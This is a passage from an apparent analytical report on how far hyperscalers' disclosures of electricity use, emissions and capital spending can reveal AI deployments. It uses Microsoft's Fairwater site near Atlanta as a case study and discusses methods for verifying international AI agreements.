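Investors can ask for more disclosure than the law requires by putting a proposal to a shareholder vote. The nonprofit As You Sow and other investor advocates asked Amazon to disclose whether AWS's rapid growth threatens Amazon's climate commitments. Techstrong IT reports that the board recommended voting against the proposal because it considered existing disclosures sufficient. Critics objected that Amazon doesn't publish AWS's emissions separately.

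In its reply, Amazon pointed out that its carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of business, fell 4% in 2024 while the business grew 11%. If both percentages use the same measure of business, total emissions, which were what concerned the investors, rose by about 6.6% (0.96 × 1.11 = 1.066). A separate location-based figure for AWS would have been more useful to the investors, and would have let outsiders estimate the data centers' electricity use without subtracting that of warehouses and shops.

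The investors behind the proposal at Meta asked how the company would meet its emissions commitments given the growing energy demand of AI and its planned data centers. PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta* reproduces the proposal, which cites plans for gas plants in Louisiana and the delayed closure of a coal plant in Nebraska. The investors worried that Meta might miss its 2030 net-zero target and face higher costs and local opposition. They allowed Meta to leave out proprietary information, so the company could have complied without publishing any new figures for its computing.

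A vote on such a proposal normally only advises the board. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 60% of the company's votes through a special class of shares. If he opposed a proposal and half of the remaining votes supported it, the result would be about 20% in favor. Low support for a proposal at Meta is therefore weak evidence that other investors are satisfied with what the company publishes.

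This route may narrow, because the SEC moved in September 2026 to scrap its rules on shareholder proposals (Beyoud 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*).

### The argument over finer figures

Companies have treated most details of data center energy use as proprietary, as the Institute for Energy Research notes, citing *Wired*. They have some reason to, since a rival that knew where a company planned to add 500 MW could bid for the same land or grid connection, and suppliers could raise their prices. Detailed plans of power and cooling systems could also help an attacker.

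These arguments are weaker for yearly electricity totals at sites already running. Meta has published these totals for named data centers for years, and Microsoft now publishes them for the places where it owns data centers, with no obvious harm to either company. The buildings are also visible from the road. Secrecy has more commercial value before construction, when residents also most need to know what is coming. Latitude Media reports that Google and Meta publish water withdrawals for every municipality where they operate, but only once a data center is running.

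Brandon Oyer, who leads energy and water for AWS in the Americas, told Latitude Media that efficiency is the best measure and that total water volumes are "just big numbers". Efficiency is a fair way to judge a data center's design, but a town needs to know total water and power use to decide whether its wells or power lines can cope. Anyone estimating how many chips are inside also needs the totals.

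Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley want mandatory annual reporting of energy use so that the public can check whether technology companies keep their promises to pay their share of utility costs (Warren's Senate office, *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The EIA estimates that answering its proposed survey would cost only about $1.16 million a year in total, or roughly $830 per response.

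ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) urges Congress to require separate figures for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and for training and inference. An operator can meter the first three. No rule in force provides the split between training and inference, which would be much harder to collect because a cloud company that rents out a cluster may not know what its customer is running. A workable rule would have to specify who classifies each hour of use and how an inspector could check the classification without reading the customer's work.

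## How small and how recent a change the sources can show

The case for watching AI through hyperscalers' accounts rests on four premises:

1. Running AI at great scale takes a lot of power and many chips.
2. Most of those chips belong to companies that publish accounts.
3. The accounts are detailed enough to show a large deployment.
4. The accounts come out soon enough to be useful.

The evidence supports the premises about scale and ownership fairly well, but it is weaker on detail and timing. The accounts show the growth of a whole company but rarely a single deployment, and companies publish their electricity figures with a delay of a year or more.

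### What one copy of a model needs

The companies with the leading closed models don't disclose how large those models are, so an open model has to serve as a substitute. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, which is widely used software for running models, says the model barely fits on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs and needs at least 16 B200s. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 of the older H100s.

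The sixteen B200s needed for one copy of Kimi K3 add only about 28 kW to a data center's average load, as much as 22 American homes. Each B200 needs up to 2,080 W, including its share of other computing equipment. *Microsoft Reports 25% Rise in CO₂ Emissions Amid Data Center Expansion* (Oladimeji, 2026) gives Microsoft's average PUE as 1.17. At that PUE and an average draw of 71% of that maximum, each B200 adds about 1.73 kW.

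A copy of a model can serve many people slowly or a few people fast. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a configuration in which each GPU produced about 5,900 tokens a second when every user received 25 a second, enough for 236 users. When every user received 260 a second, each GPU's output fell to about 200, too little for one user. At these rates, 16 GPUs could serve about 3,800 people at the lower speed or 12 at the higher one.

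A few hundred copies of a very large model don't need large amounts of power, although running AI at great scale does. The power needed for a given output is also falling. Epoch AI finds that the world's inference capacity more than triples each year, because companies are installing more chips and the chips are becoming more efficient.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI attributes 71% of AI compute to the four hyperscalers and Oracle. These companies all publish accounts, so the second premise holds for their share. Koopmanschap and Barten didn't trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. They attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

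This premise partly depends on the company accounts it is meant to support, because Epoch AI checks its ownership estimates against the capital spending reported there. Ownership also doesn't show who is using the computing power or what they are running on it. A new OpenAI deployment would appear, if at all, as a small increase in electricity use or spending at Microsoft, Oracle or another supplier.

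### Tolerances in chips and copies

Microsoft's table of electricity use by location shows even very small loads at the data centers it owns. The smallest entry, Querétaro in Mexico, averaged 0.7 MW, enough for about 420 B200s or 26 copies of Kimi K3. But Microsoft leaves out locations that together make up less than 1% of the owned data centers' use, or up to about 18 MW. The table also gives no location for a far larger load of 2.4 GW, mostly at leased data centers.

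The next table converts these gaps, and two others, into numbers of B200 chips and copies of Kimi K3, at 1.73 kW per chip and 16 chips per copy.

| Gap | Average load | B200s | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small locations missing from Microsoft's table | Up to 18 MW | 10,000 | 650 |
| A 5% error in Microsoft's electricity total | 211 MW | 122,000 | 7,600 |
| Meta's leased data centers, reported as one line (2024) | 354 MW | 205,000 | 12,800 |
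| All Microsoft load without a location | 2.4 GW | 1.4 million | 87,000 |

These are upper limits because they assume all the electricity goes to B200s and the equipment around them, while the real load includes ordinary servers and some offices. If half of Microsoft's 2.4 GW went to AI, that half could run about 700,000 B200s, or 43,000 copies. The 5% is also an assumption about how large an error a reviewer might tolerate.

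The number of copies also depends on the hardware. The 18 MW could power about 1,200 copies on B300s or 460 on H100s. Companies with many users may also combine several copies into one service. One of Nvidia's recommended set-ups for Kimi K3 has 48 GPUs, with two groups of 16 that process users' prompts and a third that generates the answers. The 18 MW could power about 220 of these set-ups.

Converting the same 18 MW into human workers gives an even wider range. That much power could run the equivalent of about 26,000 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents amount to 7 million "digital workers". At the same productivity per H100, the 18 MW would match about 380,000 people. An older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI calculates that this would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers, which would make the 18 MW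 equivalent to about 5,000.

Microsoft's company total does include the electricity for all of these places, so an outsider might notice a large deployment there instead. Suppose Microsoft added as much computing power as OpenAI had for inference in late 2025. That would take about 190,000 B200s, which would add 330 MW to Microsoft's average load, or 2.9 TWh a year.

That deployment would have raised Microsoft's growth in its latest reporting year from 24% to about 34%. But growth was almost as fast in the year to June 2022, so an outsider couldn't tell one huge AI deployment from a busy year for the cloud business. If Microsoft used chips it already had, the total might not change at all.

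Capital spending figures look more precise, but the AI share is unknown, and that matters far more than rounding. Microsoft reported $45.2 billion for the quarter to September 2026, a figure that rounding could change by at most $50 million. At $50,000 per GPU, the price Epoch AI uses for GB200 systems, which contain B200s, that would buy 1,000 GPUs, enough for about 60 copies. The low and high estimates of Microsoft's spending on AI equipment that quarter differ by $14 billion, which would buy 280,000 GPUs at the same price.

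The accounts are detailed enough to show that a company is adding hundreds of megawatts of capacity, but outsiders need other evidence, such as an announcement or a satellite image, to identify the addition as an AI deployment.

### How old the figures are

Sustainability reports are the slowest source. Amazon's is dated 1 July 2026 (Scott, 2026, *What to know about Amazon's latest Sustainability Report*), a day after Google's and eight days before Microsoft's.

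| Source | Period covered | Published | Age of the newest data | Age of the oldest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's electricity | July 2024 to June 2025 | 9 July 2026 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Meta's electricity | 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 11 months | 23 months |
| Google's electricity | 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Amazon's emissions | 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 6 months | 18 months |
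| Microsoft's quarterly results | July to September 2026 | 28 October 2026 | 4 weeks | 4 months |

Each figure grows more out of date until the next report replaces it. If Microsoft publishes its next electricity total in July 2027, the figure it replaces will cover a year that began 36 months earlier and ended 24 months earlier.

An old electricity figure can still be a fair guide to a company's power demand but a very poor guide to how much AI it can run. The electricity use in Microsoft's latest figure was, on average, 18 months old when the company published it. If that use kept growing at 24% a year, it had risen by about 38% in the meantime. If Microsoft's inference capacity grew as fast as the world's, it had risen more than fivefold.

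Quarterly spending can help estimate electricity use before it is reported, but only roughly. Microsoft expects its capex to rise 44% in calendar 2026. If its electricity use again grew 40% to 50% as fast as capex, it would rise 18% to 22% that year. The difference between the low and high estimates is about 1.8 TWh, enough to run roughly 120,000 B200s for a year.

Hyperscalers sign power contracts years before they use the electricity, so the contracts don't show when new computers will start running. Google's contract for the Duane Arnold nuclear plant, for example, doesn't show when Google will switch on the computers in Iowa, or whether they will run on other power before the plant restarts.

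### One data center near Atlanta

Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, shows how these delays combine at one site. The landlord, Blackstone-owned QTS, announced the campus in August 2022 as Project Excalibur, and Microsoft's first two buildings there opened in October 2025. Their first full year of electricity use should become public in July 2028, if Microsoft keeps to its schedule.

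| Date | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | QTS announces the campus | Press reports, state planning application |
| April 2023 | Land clearing begins | Satellite images |
| May 2025 | The city allows occupancy of the first building | City records |
| October 2025 | Two buildings open, with 321 MW for computing | Microsoft's announcement, satellite images |
| June 2026 | Two more open, for a total of 636 MW | Satellite images |
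| July 2027 (expected) | About eight months of electricity use | Part of Microsoft's company total |
| July 2028 (expected) | First full year of electricity use | Part of Microsoft's company total |

Three years before the opening, planning documents gave a good idea of the site's scale. Bisnow's *QTS' 'Project Excalibur' To Span 7M SF In Fayetteville* describes an application to the state for 16 data center buildings on about 615 acres, with construction starting in 2023 and ending by 2032. The documents gave little indication of whose computers would go there, because QTS rents to many companies and doesn't disclose its customers.

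Microsoft announced the site in November 2025, after it had opened. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* presents it as part of a network built for AI, a detail the electricity table doesn't include for any location. But according to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company gave neither the construction cost nor the annual electricity use, only "multigigawatts" for the whole network.

Even the address took some work to find. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that the data center was in Fayetteville but wouldn't say where. The newspaper requested the city's records and found that only the QTS campus had a suitable building with a certificate allowing it to open as a data center. The city had issued no other such certificates in five years, which made the building easy to identify. In a place like Northern Virginia, the same kind of search might have turned up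 dozens of candidates.

**Spending** on the site is split between companies. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the first two buildings and their equipment cost $12.2 billion. The buildings' 321 MW would support about 154,000 B200s at 2,080 W each. At $50,000 each, those chips would cost Microsoft about $7.7 billion, nearly half of what it spent on all short-lived assets in the quarter before the site opened, although the chips probably arrived over several quarters. Microsoft's quarterly results don't link any of this spending to Georgia. The landlord, QTS, raises money for the buildings, and Hoodline (2026) covers lenders' interest in the company and its Fayetteville campus.

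**Electricity figures** have so far been misleading about Atlanta. Microsoft's 2026 table lists the city with an average load of 1.3 MW. By the time Microsoft published that figure, Fairwater alone had 636 MW of computing equipment, which would draw about 530 MW on average, including overhead. The table is accurate, but it covers only data centers that Microsoft owns and a year that ended before Fairwater opened.

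Fairwater will also be missing from later editions if Microsoft continues to list only owned data centers. The Atlanta figure could still rise, because the company has bought more than 480 acres nearby for its own data centers. An analyst who saw the figure jump in 2028 might mistake those data centers' electricity use for Fairwater's.

Fairwater should be large enough to affect Microsoft's total electricity use. If its equipment ran at 71% of maximum power from the day the site opened, Fairwater used about 1.8 TWh in the year to June 2026. That would be a fifth of the increase in Microsoft's electricity use if the total grew 24% again. Running all four buildings for a full year would take about 4.6 TWh, more than the 3.1 TWh used in Boydton, the highest figure in the table.

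By the time Microsoft publishes the electricity use of its Fairwater Atlanta data center, the site may no longer stand out. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, ranked it as the world's largest in December 2025, when it could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Eleven months later, Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* listed an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, more than three times Fairwater's capacity when Lee ranked it. Microsoft had not yet published Fairwater's electricity use for any month.

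Satellite images and city records were much quicker, and they cover many sites. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW for computing equipment. Its figures are estimates. In May 2026, two more buildings were going up on the Fayetteville campus, but Epoch AI didn't know whether Microsoft would be the tenant.

### The role of open sources in verifying an agreement

Proposals for verifying international AI agreements mostly use public documents and images to decide where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six main methods: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Financial audits, satellite images, suppliers' records and open-source information are among 15 supplementary methods. According to the paper,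 each of these is too limited or too easy to defeat to verify compliance without the main methods.

Microsoft's electricity table is the most detailed from any hyperscaler, but it is too coarse to reveal someone using thousands of advanced chips for several months, because the small locations it may omit could hold about 10,000 B200s. An agreement that applied only to clusters of several hundred thousand chips would be easier to check against company disclosures, though inspectors would still need the clusters' addresses.

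Other proposals rely more on remote evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes satellite images and energy monitoring among its methods for finding undeclared data centers, and suggests that smaller violations may require more precise measurements of energy use. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to assess states' declarations about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Economists similarly use electricity data to check official economic statistics.

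The comparison with economic statistics fits because hyperscalers' electricity totals are most useful for checking a figure from another source. Suppose Microsoft had declared that it had 3 million B200s in use throughout the year to June 2025. They would have drawn about 5.2 GW, more than the 4.2 GW the whole company used, so the declaration would have to be wrong. A declaration of 500,000 would imply 0.9 GW, and one of a million would imply 1.7 GW. Either could be true, depending on how much of the company's electricity went to AI.

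Satellite images have a similar limitation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellites as ready to use within a year for spotting the construction of data centers, chip factories and power plants, but describes their ability to distinguish AI data centers from others as doubtful. Microsoft's announcement about Fairwater established that the site was for AI, so public sources can complement each other well when a company is willing to talk about a site.

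*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that open-source information and monitoring of published research might work against parties that break the rules openly, and leaves secret projects to intelligence agencies. Nuclear inspectors already collect scientific literature in this way. Hyperscalers' accounts seem to be the same kind of evidence, since companies write them for investors and customers and choose much of what they include.

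Koopmanschap and Barten would use records to track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, which is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips and the memory they need. If the records were complete, inspectors would need other evidence mainly at the start of an agreement, to find the chips already in use. Hyperscalers' published figures could help inspectors decide which of the parties' declarations to question first. For Microsoft, inspectors would have 29 places to compare with the table and would need a list of leased data centers for most of the rest.
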